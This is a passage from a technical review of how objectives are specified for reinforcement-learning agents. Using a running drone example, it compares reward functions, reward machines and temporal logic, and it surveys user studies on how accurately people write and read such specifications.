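The penalty multiplies the expected discounted number of steps the drone spends in O, which is 1 on the direct route and 5p on the outer one. From p = 0.2 upwards, the outer route has at least as many, so a higher penalty cannot make it the better choice. At p = 0.3, only values of r below −0.48 work, and these would reward the drone for touching the building. With a discount factor closer to 1, penalties stop working at a lower p. At γ = 0.99, a stuck drone's discounted steps add up to 100, so no penalty works once p reaches 0.01.

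The engineer can solve this by adding a marker that records whether the drone has ever touched O. If the drone gets its point for reaching q only when it has not touched O, the direct route earns nothing and the outer route earns 0.8(1 − p), which is higher for every p below 1. Applying a penalty of r only at the first contact, while still giving the point for q, would not be enough, because the outer route would score higher only if r > 0.8p/(1 − p), which still depends on p. The example is therefore an argument against rewards without memory, and a person can add that memory by hand.

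### Operators that expire at random

In LTL, the task is ¬in_O U at_q, and the formula is the same for every p. But general LTL formulas are hard to learn from, for reasons explained below, so Littman and colleagues changed the meaning of the operators. In their geometric LTL (GLTL), each temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. The agent fails if "eventually" or "until" expires before the agent has done what the operator requires, and succeeds if "always" expires before the agent has broken the rule.

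Software turns the formula into an automaton with these random expiries built in, combines it with the environment and gives a reward of 1 for reaching an accepting state, so maximising the reward maximises the chance of satisfying the GLTL formula. In the example with two routes, the policy that maximises this reward takes the outer route for every p below 1.

In one demonstration, the agent had to avoid blue cells until it reached a red one, and then go to a green one. It walked around a blue wall to get to red and then straight through the wall to green, because blue cells were no longer forbidden. The memory needed to track progress through the formula increased the number of states from 25 to 98.

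Someone also has to choose the chance of expiry, and this choice can change the agent's behaviour just as a penalty can. Suppose that a 10-step route to q succeeds 90% of the time and a 60-step route always succeeds. Under ordinary LTL, the long route is better. If "eventually" expires with a 1% chance per step, the short route succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81, and the long one with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, so the agent takes the short route. To prevent this, the owner has to set the chance of expiry below about 0.21% per step, or below 0.021% if both routes are ten times as long. GLTL removes the dependence on p in the original example, where both routes take equally long, but in general the right setting still depends on the environment's timescale.

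Late violations also count for less, because the rule may already have expired. With a 1% chance of expiry at each step, an "always" rule against entering O has about a 45% chance of expiring within 60 steps.

### Tasks that no Markovian reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask more generally which tasks a Markovian reward can express. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy is worse.

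Their simplest interesting counterexample has two states, both of which the agent visits, and two actions. The agent must choose a different action in each state, and either assignment is acceptable. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state. Any combination of optimal actions is also an optimal policy, so the two policies that use the same action in both states are optimal too. No Markovian reward can exclude these without also excluding an acceptable policy.

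A more natural case is an agent on a grid that may move in any direction but must then keep to it. With one proposition for each direction of movement, LTL can express this as:

G north ∨ G south ∨ G east ∨ G west

The formula's automaton records the direction of the first move. Once this record is part of the agent's state, a Markovian reward works too.

Tasks that no Markovian reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markovian rewards could express only some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

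They also give an efficient test, which compares the acceptable policies with every policy that differs from one of them by a single action. The test either finds a reward that ranks these policies correctly or reports that none exists. But it requires a list of acceptable policies and a complete model of the environment, and a drone owner would have neither.

They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. The problem in Hungry Thirsty is less severe because one reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], is valid in every layout, even though many experts wrote rewards that were valid in only some.

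### What discounting does to a compiled formula

A reward that depends on history still cannot express every logical formula. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that, even for "eventually reach q", no single discounted reward gives the right policy for all transition probabilities, including rewards that depend on the whole history.

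Discounting penalises delay, while "eventually" does not. Suppose the drone can choose between two doors to q. The first opens at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise jams forever. The second has a 1% chance of opening at each attempt. The second door is better under the formula, because a drone that keeps trying will get through. With a reward of 1 for getting through and γ = 0.99, however, the first door has a value of 0.9 and the second only about 0.50. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the second value to 0.99, but if that door opened only once in 100,000 attempts, its value would be 0.09. For any discount factor below 1, the drone will choose wrongly if the second door opens rarely enough.

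*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) gives an example in which no discount factor helps. A robot must patrol four rooms, A, B, C and D, forever. A dangling wire blocks the short way from A to B. The robot can reach B through D and C and then return the same way. It can also try to fix the wire. Success opens the short loop, but the attempt has a one-in-five chance of disabling the robot for good. The natural way to translate this task into rewards is to give one whenever the robot completes a round.

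To put numbers on this, suppose that walking between neighbouring rooms takes 10 steps and that the repair takes no time. A round then takes 60 steps on the safe route and 40 on the short loop. With 1 point per round and γ = 0.99, the returns are:

safe: γ⁶⁰ / (1 − γ⁶⁰) ≈ 1.21

risky: 0.8 × γ⁴⁰ / (1 − γ⁴⁰) ≈ 1.62

The risky policy has a higher expected return even as γ approaches 1, because it completes 50% more rounds in the same time and fails in only 20% of runs. Yet the risky robot has only a 0.8 probability of patrolling forever, while the safe one is certain to do so. An engineer could add a penalty of just over 2 points for breaking the robot, but that figure depends on the length of the rounds and the risk of the repair.

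Hahn and colleagues combine an automaton for endless runs with a reward at each transition. The agent first maximises the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often, then chooses the policy with the highest discounted reward among those that achieve this. Their robot learned to patrol without touching the wire. The drawback of this strict order, as with the car that never leaves its garage, is that even a one-in-a-million risk outweighs any saving in time.

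Alur and colleagues show that reward machines can faithfully express "eventually" and "always" if the long-run average reward per step replaces the discounted return. For "keep returning to q forever", they prove that no single machine based only on the propositions works in every environment. They left open whether software could build a suitable machine for each environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that software can do this for every LTL formula without knowing the transition probabilities.

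Other translations keep discounting but have a parameter that must be close enough to 1. How close depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know, so people pick a high default and hope it is high enough. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls the existing methods with such guarantees impractical because of these settings and because the methods need so much data.

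The drone can avoid these problems because its flights are short. If a flight lasts at most 500 steps and the drone's only reward is 1 point at the end of a successful flight, its average undiscounted return equals its probability of satisfying the formula. The compiled reward then fully preserves the formula's meaning. But an untrained drone can hardly learn from such a sparse reward, and the shaping that SPECTRL adds to help it can change the ranking of policies when outcomes are random.

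### Learning from a limited number of trials

Even with a faithful objective, the agent has to learn how its environment works from a limited number of trials. The usual standard for such learning is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. An algorithm meets it if, for any tolerance ε and failure rate δ, it finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of trials it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Some algorithms meet this standard for discounted rewards.

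*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable only if its truth can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. "Eventually reach q" fails this condition because a drone that has not reached q after a million steps may still reach it later.

Their proof uses two environments that look the same. Suppose that the drone hovers between two gates, one leading to q and the other to a hangar with no exit. At each attempt, it gets through the gate it has chosen with probability p. In one environment, q is behind the left gate, and in the other it is behind the right. Until the drone gets through a gate, its trials contain no information about which environment it is in, and no way of guessing is right more than half the time in both. The chance of N failed attempts in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ.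 To keep the failure rate below δ, the drone therefore needs at least this many attempts:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, that is 16 attempts if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since nobody knows p beforehand, no fixed number of attempts is sure to be enough.

Safety rules have the same problem, as Alur and colleagues proved independently. Suppose a drone can hover in two places, one safe and the other with a one-in-a-million chance per step that a gust will blow it into O. Over an endless run, hovering in the first place satisfies G ¬in_O with probability 1 and hovering in the second does so with probability 0, but a million trials may show no difference between them. Over a flight of 1,000 steps, the probabilities are 1 and 0.999, so confusing the two places hardly matters.

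Yang and colleagues also ran existing LTL algorithms on a problem like the one with the gates. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed more samples to find a good policy reliably. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible environment after a number of trials fixed in advance, but the algorithms may still succeed without one. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that an agent can approach the best policy if it trains without limit.

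### Ways to restore the guarantee

The simplest remedy is to add a deadline. "Reach q within 500 steps" is PAC-learnable because 500 steps are enough to determine whether the agent succeeded. Deadlines are clumsy in plain LTL, where "stay above the building for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 parts, but other languages have shorter ways to write them. The drone's task is also PAC-learnable because its flights have a maximum length. The finite version of LTL would not be enough without that maximum, since flights of unlimited length would raise the same difficulty as endless ones.

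Knowledge of the environment can also help. For example, if an engineer can guarantee that no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, the algorithm can calculate how long to keep trying. Alternatively, an algorithm can stop when its time runs out and report how far its policy might be from the best, though in the worst case it reports that the policy might be as bad as possible.

The remaining option is to change what the operators mean, as GLTL does. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that GLTL and simple reward machines are both PAC-learnable. Their condition is that, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps after which the rest of the run can change the score by no more than that tolerance. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, for example, rewards after the first 459 steps make up less than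 1% of the highest possible return. Likewise, a GLTL operator with a 1% chance of expiring at each step has less than a 1% chance of lasting more than 459 steps.

This is also why discounted rewards cannot faithfully express "eventually". They are learnable because the distant future hardly affects the score, but an agent that arrives in the distant future still satisfies the formula. An owner who wants a guarantee from a limited number of trials in an unknown environment has to give up the unlimited "eventually". For most practical tasks this is a small loss, because a drone that arrives after a million steps is useless.

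### Preferences and impossible tasks

An LTL objective ranks policies by how often they satisfy the formula, so a policy that succeeds 95% of the time ranks above one that succeeds 90% of the time. But it treats all successful runs as equally good and all failed runs as equally bad.

Hahn and colleagues illustrate what a logical formula alone cannot express with a robot that has to bring mail and coffee to an office. Either order is acceptable, but collecting the mail first is better because the coffee stays hot. If the formula requires this order, a delivery with lukewarm coffee counts as a complete failure. If it leaves the order out, the robot has no incentive to collect the mail first. Their combined machine makes both deliveries the logical requirement and adds a small reward for the preferred order.

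The gap is wider when the task is impossible. If region O completely surrounds q, every policy satisfies the drone's formula with probability 0, so all policies are optimal. Staying on the ground ranks the same as entering O for a single step or circling until the fuel runs out.

Quantitative semantics can rank these failures, but the ranking may depend on the units. Suppose the score for reaching q is 1 minus the distance in metres, and a flight's overall score is the lowest of its parts' scores. The last column shows the result of measuring the distance to O in centimetres instead.

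| Flight | Score with O in metres | Score with O in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the ground, 20 m from q | −19 | −19 |
| Turns back at the edge of O, 6 m from q | −5 | −5 |
| Goes 0.5 m into O but visits q and returns to p | −0.5 | −50 |

The best flight enters the building if distance is measured in metres, but turns back if it is measured in centimetres. The owner has never said which flight they would prefer, so the choice of unit determines which one counts as best.

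Added rewards state the preference more directly. The owner could give 10 points for a complete flight, 6 for a safe return without having visited q, and 0 for anything else. If every failed attempt to reach q means losing the drone, then without discounting the drone should try only when its chance of success is above 60%. These numbers are easier to choose than a penalty per step in O, because the owner can set them by deciding how likely success must be to justify risking the drone. That threshold also does not depend on the length of the detour. But every further outcome needs its own value, so the owner is again designing a reward, now for whole flights instead of single steps.

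*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating an objective. It counts one as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment. LTL, reward machines and long-run average rewards can each express a task that the other two cannot. The most general formalisms, such as arbitrary functions from trajectories to numbers, can express far more, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical algorithm can optimise them in general. They advise practitioners to learn several formalisms and choose one for each task.

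### Formulas that contain numbers and data

What a specification can express also depends on its propositions. If the labelling function outputs only at_q, at_p, in_O and fuel_left, no formula can require the drone to stay below 50 metres. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) studies this dependence formally and gives conditions under which a set of propositions is sufficient for a particular task.

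Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, let people write the underlying facts directly into the formula. Their example is a warehouse robot that must find a particular box before delivering it. In ordinary LTL, the formula would contain a proposition such as at_box, and someone would write separate code to check the robot's position, the label on the box and its weight. In their first-order version, the condition itself is part of the formula:

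(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ id = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

An SMT solver, a general-purpose program that checks logical statements about numbers and other data, then determines whether the condition holds. To send the robot to another box, a user changes the position and the label without writing new code. A reader can also see what counts as being "at the box", which a labelling function would hide. The truncated LTL that Li and colleagues used already allowed comparisons of numbers, but the new version also covers data such as lists and database records.

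This range makes the language harder to use. The writer has to think about variables, data types and arithmetic, and must choose kinds of data that a solver can handle. The resulting line is also harder to read than the "at_box" it replaces. Some features of the full logic, such as comparing a variable's current value with its value at the next step, can lead to questions that no program is guaranteed to answer, so Olivieri and colleagues identify a restricted version that avoids the problems caused by the logic itself. Someone still has to supply the values of x, y and weight.

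The rewards are sparse as well, so Olivieri and colleagues combine the reuse of experience across machine states with hindsight experience replay (HER). After a failed run, the software treats a place the robot reached as the goal, so the robot still learns how to get there. This works because the goal's coordinates appear in the formula. On tasks with complex goals, a version of this method tailored to the formulas was essential. Olivieri and colleagues expect their language to make new tasks in the same environment significantly faster to specify, but their experiments did not test this.

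## How well people write and read goals, rewards and temporal logic

The case for declarative specifications depends on people being able to write and check them. The simplest declarative objective is a goal in the planning sense, a list of facts that must be true at the end. Rani and colleagues expected non-experts to get goals right more often than reward functions, but their results did not support this.

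### Goals and rewards written by non-experts

Fifteen people recruited online wrote objectives, and another 15 interpreted them. Most had never taken a course in AI. Each person worked on three simulated tasks: moving a suitcase, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a car that also had to charge its battery.

The writers watched a video of the target behaviour and then specified it both as a goal and as a reward. For a goal, they chose from a list of six or seven facts. For a reward, they filled in a grid of scores, one for each pair of a fact and an action. For example, a score of 50 for "the robot is holding the suitcase" and "exit the task" gives the robot 50 points for finishing with the suitcase in its hand. With four or five actions, the grid had 24 to 35 cells.

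The interpreters saw a goal or a reward and picked the behaviour that it would produce from three videos.

| | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when writing | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Correct when predicting | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Mental demand of writing (0 to 20) | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Mental demand of predicting (0 to 20) | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average time to write (presumably seconds) | 82 | 149 |
| Average time to predict (presumably seconds) | 83 | 91 |

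The writers got 21 of 45 rewards right and only 8 of 45 goals. Four of the correct rewards also allowed other behaviours, but even without those four, the writers did better with rewards than with goals.

The usual mistake people made in writing a goal was to include a fact that was true only in the middle of the video. Someone who had watched the robot carry a suitcase and put it down might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" along with the suitcase's final location. No final state can satisfy both. The drone's owner would make the same mistake by listing both at_q and at_p. A reward avoids this conflict because it can give separate points for an intermediate fact.

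Temporal logic can express what these people apparently meant, with a formula such as F(holding ∧ F delivered). Their mistake is therefore evidence against goals that describe only the end of a run, not against declarative guidance in general. But they may not have been able to write the formula themselves.

In two follow-ups, the gap between goals and rewards largely disappeared. In one, the videos marked the moment when a fact became false, and five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In the other, 15 people did only the suitcase task and scored facts without pairing them with actions. They got 10 of 15 right with each method. Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are about equally good at both. The samples are too small to establish that, but the results give no reason to think that goals are easier to get right.

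People still preferred goals. In the main study, 87% of the writers found them easier and 73% found them more intuitive. Goals took a little over half as long to write as rewards, and the difference in mental demand was also statistically significant. Among the interpreters, 87% thought goals were easier to predict from, but their accuracy was almost the same with rewards. The differences in time and mental demand for interpreters were not significant.

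The tasks were also deterministic, and the agents could not get stuck in a loop. The non-experts therefore never had to foresee a common problem in reward design, like that of the agent that stands at the water to collect points.

### Four ways to program a household robot

In a much larger study from the same year, *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues asked people to program a simulated robot in a four-room home. After exclusions, the study had 409 participants, about a third of them with some programming experience. Each participant used one of four methods for three of ten tasks, such as delivering coffee to a person who might be in any room.

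In all four methods, participants dragged blocks into place on a screen. A program counted as correct only if it worked in every simulated trial. Tasks with random elements had five trials with different starting conditions.

| Method | What the user supplies | Correct programs | Average number of blocks | Usability score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Steps in order, with loops and conditions | 72.4% | 6.2 | 67.9 |
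| Trigger-action | Rules of the form "if this happens, do that" | 67.9% | 10.2 | 68.9 |
| Goal-only | Goals, each with a priority | 59.9% | 2.8 | 61.6 |
| Full | Goals, possible actions and relevant facts about the state | 50.7% | 8.7 | 54.5 |

Participants did worst with the full method, which required them to define most of the decision problem themselves. Of those who got it wrong, 49% had left out states or actions that the robot needed. The goal-only method avoids this error by including every state and action automatically, which saves the user work but requires more computation.

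Ayalew and colleagues call the goal-only method a viable alternative to conventional programming. Its programs were less than half as long as sequential ones, but significantly fewer of them were correct. The share of correct programs was also eight percentage points lower than with trigger-action rules, though that gap could be due to chance. The shorter programs did not save time, as participants needed about five minutes per task with every method.

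The goal-only method outperformed trigger-action rules when there were many possibilities to cover, on a task like fetching a toy that might be in any room. A person writing rules has to tell the robot how to search, while a person stating a goal only has to say where the toy should end up.

The most common error, already familiar from the work of Rani and colleagues, was entering every step of the task as a goal instead of the final outcome. Of the participants whose goal-only programs failed, 34% did this. Another 20% stated a goal that contradicted the intended result from the robot's point of view. The robot perceived only the room it was in and remembered nothing, so it could confirm that the kitchen was free of toys only by being in the kitchen and seeing none. Most people would not describe a tidy kitchen that way.

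Participants could watch the robot try out their programs before submitting them. Computing a policy for a goal-only program typically took about a twentieth of a second on a laptop, so a user could correct a mistake almost at once, but about 40% of the goal-only programs were still wrong. Each check would take far longer with an agent that needs hours of training.

### From priorities to rewards

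Ayalew and colleagues had users mark each goal as low, medium or high priority, and software gave 1, 3 or 5 points to every state in which the goal held. They did not ask users to choose the rewards themselves because they expected people to struggle with the numbers.

In one task, the robot had to stay in the kitchen but leave whenever a person came in. A user might give "away from the person" high priority and "in the kitchen" low priority. If the points for two goals add up, the states have these values:

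| Where the robot is | High and low priority | Both medium |
|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen, alone | 6 | 6 |
| In another room, alone | 5 | 3 |
| In the kitchen with the person | 1 | 3 |
| In another room with the person | 0 | 0 |

If the priorities are in the right order, the robot raises its reward from 1 to 5 by leaving the kitchen when the person arrives. If both goals have medium priority, it gains nothing by leaving. Of the participants who submitted incorrect goal-only programs, 30% did not set a clear priority order in this task.

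The user sees only three labels, but the robot still maximises a sum of points. Two medium goals together are worth 6 points, which is more than one high-priority goal. Distance also matters because Ayalew and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.92. If the robot can achieve only one of two goals, and the high-priority one takes 20 steps longer, discounting over those extra steps reduces its 5 points to 0.94, so the robot chooses the low-priority goal. Such conflicts may be rare in a small house with a few goals, but a user who met one would have no number to adjust.

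### Checking what a formula allows

Neither of these studies involved temporal logic. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can check specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), the relative of LTL for numerical measurements. They also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone except the papers' own authors.

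Their 62 participants came from the general public and from research groups that work with formal logic. Each saw 30 starting positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with the rules that the robot would follow. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. There were three possible answers:

- every permitted plan wins;
- no plan can satisfy the rules;
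- the rules permit a plan that loses.

Participants scored 13.6 out of 30 on average (45%), compared with 33% expected from random guessing. But half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "every permitted plan wins" would have averaged 50%.

Siu and colleagues presented the rules as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants liked the English version best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, which Siu told MIT News (2023) was around 45%. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot be the main difficulty.

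The 13 participants familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but familiarity was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1). They were also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong, so a drone owner could not rely on an expert's confidence as a sign that a formula is right. The other 49 participants were slightly more confident in their correct answers, but the difference was too small to be useful.

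Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but when the rules permitted a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. This imbalance matters for safety. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

The drone's owner could easily do the same. Suppose that the formula lacks the rule about region O:

F(at_q ∧ F at_p) ∧ G fuel_left

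The owner imagines a flight that goes around the building, sees that it satisfies the formula, and approves the formula. But a flight straight through the building also satisfies it. The owner has to look for the worst flight that the formula allows to notice the problem.

This helps to explain why Rani and colleagues' interpreters did much better, with over 90% correct. They only had to match an objective to one of three videos, while Siu and colleagues' participants had to consider every plan the rules allowed.

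In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people search more actively. In a similar game, some participants had to supply three winning trajectories that obeyed the rules before calling a specification valid, or one losing trajectory before calling it invalid. One group of these participants also had software that checked whether each trajectory obeyed the rules.

Across all groups, accuracy was 65%, where guessing between the two answers would have given 50%.

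| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No trajectories required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Trajectories required | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories required and checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

Participants spent almost twice as long, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. In the group without software checks, 34% of the trajectories broke the rules they were supposed to obey. Even a correct example could mislead, because three winning trajectories do not rule out a losing one. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could do this by finding plans that only just satisfy the rules and showing them to the person.

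### Three misunderstandings of temporal logic

People also make mistakes with much shorter formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying this after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience objected.

They first had 90 students write questions about LTL for one another and collected the wrong answers. They then gave the most revealing questions to three more groups: 57 students on the same course a year later, 29 researchers who had worked with LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. These are the error rates for translation in each direction:

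| | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| From English to a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was about twice as hard as reading them, and a person guiding an agent has to write them. Even the researchers got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. The questions were about a panel of three lights or the features of a locomotive, but people can make the same mistakes when guiding the drone. For each flight in the table, what the person means differs from what the formula requires.

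| Formula | What the person takes it to mean | Example flight | What the person expects | What the formula does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬at_p U at_q | Stay away from p unless you have been to q | Hovers at the start and never reaches q | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| ¬in_O | Never enter O | Starts outside O, then flies through it | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| F(photo ∧ X G ¬photo) | Take exactly one photograph | Takes photographs at steps 3, 5 and 8, then flies on to p | Rejects it | Accepts it |

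The formula ¬at_p U at_q requires a drone to stay away from p until it reaches q, and also to reach q at some point. Many people overlook the second requirement. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud made this mistake, as did two of the researchers. If a drone owner applies the formula to every flight, jobs that do not involve q become impossible.

The formula ¬in_O lacks the "always" operator, so it applies only to the first step. Leaving out "always" was the most common error when people wrote formulas, and it appeared in at least one answer to every writing question. It is also the most dangerous of the three errors for a learning agent, because a compiler would translate the formula as written. The drone would satisfy the rule before moving and could then enter the building without losing any reward.

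The photograph formula fails because "eventually" can refer to any step. The drone can take as many photographs as it likes, since the last of them is followed by none. People seem to expect "eventually" to stop at the first photograph. Twelve of the 57 students and two researchers in formal methods made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. A correct version is:

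¬photo U (photo ∧ X G ¬photo)

It rules out any photograph before the one inside the brackets as well as any after it. (The drone still has to fly to p, so there is a next step for X to refer to.)

These participants had no software to show them what their formulas allowed. Such software might have caught some errors. But software that checks an agent against a formula confirms only that the agent satisfies the formula. If the owner has left out "always", a drone that crosses O after takeoff will pass the check.

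### Patterns and restricted languages

A specification pattern is a template with a descriptive name and blanks to fill in. Software can produce the formula from it, so people don't have to combine the operators themselves. Menghi and colleagues drew their patterns from hundreds of mission descriptions in ordinary language. The drone's owner could pick one pattern for visiting q and then p, and another for avoiding O. The avoidance pattern already contains "always", so the owner cannot forget it.

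The best evidence for patterns comes from *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language and property specification patterns* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019), an experiment that compared how well 215 participants could express compliance rules in these three languages. The event processing language describes patterns in a stream of events, for software that monitors a running system. Overall, people wrote the most correct specifications with property specification patterns, though more advanced users seemed to do equally well with the event language.

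This supports a limited version of the premise, that people write declarative guidance more accurately when they do not have to write LTL. However, the participants were not instructing a learning agent, and the comparison did not include reward functions. Patterns also leave some decisions to the user, who must still notice that the drone could pass over p on its way to q and choose the pattern that allows or forbids it.

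A restricted language can prevent some of the same mistakes. In SPECTRL, "ensuring" applies to every step, so users don't need a separate "always", and neither SPECTRL nor the early version of Inkling has an "until" to misread. Their developers did not measure how well outsiders could write in them. Ayalew and colleagues tested another restricted declarative language, a goal-only interface. Removing the hard parts made programs shorter, but the results suggest some caution because people still confused the steps with the outcome.

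Even the choice of a keyword can cause errors. Some of Greenman and colleagues' students used Electrum, a language that wrote the "next" operator as "after". Asked for a light that turns off in the next state whenever it is on, and on again in the state after that, one answer was:

always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)

The student used "after" to link two events, as in English. In Electrum, "after" means "in the next state", and the language silently inserts an "and" between adjacent terms. The resulting formula requires the light to be on and off at the same time, which is impossible. An agent trained on such a formula could never succeed, and its owner might blame the learning algorithm.

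The course later switched to the name "next_state", which seemed to help. Greenman and colleagues also persuaded the board of Alloy, the modelling tool that Electrum extends, to change the rule about the hidden "and", so a line like this one now causes an error message. They suggest adding a version of "eventually" that stops at the first match, since so many people already read "eventually" that way.

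### Pictures and teaching tools

There is less evidence that visual forms help. The decision trees in Siu and colleagues' study did not improve accuracy, and participants disagreed about whether trees were the easiest format or the hardest. Ayalew and colleagues used coloured blocks for all four methods, so their study cannot show whether blocks are better than text. Greenman and colleagues mention a graphical tool for filling in templates, developed with industry partners, but they report no results from users.

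They also mention Iltis, a tool for teaching logic whose exercises resemble their translation questions, but again give no results for learners. Teachers could use the translation questions to look for misconceptions, although a wrong answer does not always show what the learner misunderstood. Citing research on education, Greenman and colleagues also warn that explaining the correct meaning is often not enough to remove a misconception. Hurley and colleagues' experiment lasted only one session, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from longer practice.

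### Judging examples instead of writing formulas

A person who cannot write a formula may still be able to tell whether a flight is acceptable. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use such judgements to find the formula:

1. The user labels a few trajectories as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. Software lists the formulas up to a certain size that agree with all the labels, and takes the smallest as its current guess.
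3. It compares this guess with a rival formula and looks for a trajectory that satisfies only one of them. If none exists, the two mean the same thing and it discards the rival.
4. Otherwise, the user labels the trajectory, and the software removes every formula that disagrees with the new label.
5. The process repeats until no remaining formula differs from the guess.

For the drone, two candidate formulas might be F(at_q ∧ F at_p) and the same formula with the added clause ¬at_p U at_q. They differ on a flight that visits p, then q, then p again. The software would show this flight to the owner, who might never have thought of it. Similarly, it would separate G ¬in_O from ¬in_O by showing a flight that starts outside the building and then enters it. Siu and colleagues' participants failed to look for unusual cases like these.

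The user can also answer questions in plain language. In Roy and Huang's example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

When prompted to say whether the software's current guess lacks something, the user answers that a delivery should follow a pickup. The software then tries formulas that imply this requirement before others and finds the right one after 16 labels, compared with 20 without the hint.

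Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. The software found all 36 when it compared its guess with every rival formula. After ten initial labelled trajectories, it needed 6.2 more on average if any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 more if the trajectories had to be feasible in a particular environment. Correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16%. A wrong hint could not prevent success as long as the software used hints only to decide which formulas to try first.

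In Roy and Huang's experiments, a program that knew the target formula supplied all the labels, so none were wrong. When people taught a robot by clicking buttons in another study, almost a third of the clicks were wrong, but the robot's software tolerated some mistakes. Roy and Huang's software removes a formula after a single conflict, so one wrong label could eliminate the formula the owner wants. People may find it easier to judge a whole flight than a single move, but Roy and Huang did not test this with people.

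### The missing comparison

None of these studies had the same people write both a reward function and a temporal logic formula for a learning agent. Rani and colleagues came closest, but the goals in their study described only final states. They left a comparison with reward machines to future work.

Combining results from separate studies does not fill the gap, even though some of the numbers look comparable. Greenman and colleagues' students wrote 53% of their formulas correctly. In Rani and colleagues' main study, 47% of the rewards were correct, and in the study of 30 experts, 47% were valid in the harder layout. But "correct" means something different in each case:

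- A formula had to agree with the intended one on every possible trajectory.
- A non-expert's reward had to make one trajectory optimal, and the participant had just watched that trajectory on video.
- An expert's reward had to produce a policy that kept the agent fed for as long as possible, and nobody showed the expert what that policy looked like.

The studies also differed in their participants and tasks. Greenman and colleagues' students had taken lectures on LTL, while most of Rani and colleagues' participants had no training in AI. Ayalew and colleagues' users wrote neither numbers nor formulas, and Siu and colleagues' participants wrote nothing.

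A fair experiment could use the drone's task, which both forms can express. Each participant would write a reward and a formula in random order, with the same labelling function and the same chance to train a drone and make corrections. The researchers would record the total time each form took, then test the drones on maps the participants had not seen. These maps would reveal errors in both rewards and formulas, such as a penalty too low to make the drone take a longer detour, or a missing "always" that matters only where the shortest route crosses the building.

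## Giving a trained agent new instructions

An agent trained on one formula normally has to train again to follow another. This weakens the last premise in the case for declarative specifications, which is that formulas are easy to change. The agent's policy takes only the state as input, and the reward shapes the policy only during training, so raising the penalty for region O from 5 to 10 has no effect on a trained drone. Adding the automaton's state to the input does not solve the problem, because a new formula's automaton has states that did not occur in training.

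Some restraining bolts let an authority switch norms on and off without retraining if the agent has already learned them. To follow a formula it was not trained on, the policy needs the formula as an input. The network then computes π(a | s, φ), the probability of taking action a in state s given the current instruction φ, instead of π(a | s). Researchers call success on an unseen formula without further training "zero-shot" generalisation.

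### Training on many formulas

The methods differ in detail but share a procedure:

1. At the start of a run, software picks an instruction at random. Some methods sample whole formulas, and others sample the smaller subgoals that formulas break down into.
2. After every step, the labelling function determines which propositions are true, and the software updates its record of what remains to be done.
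3. The network receives the sensor readings and an encoding of the remaining task, and chooses an action.
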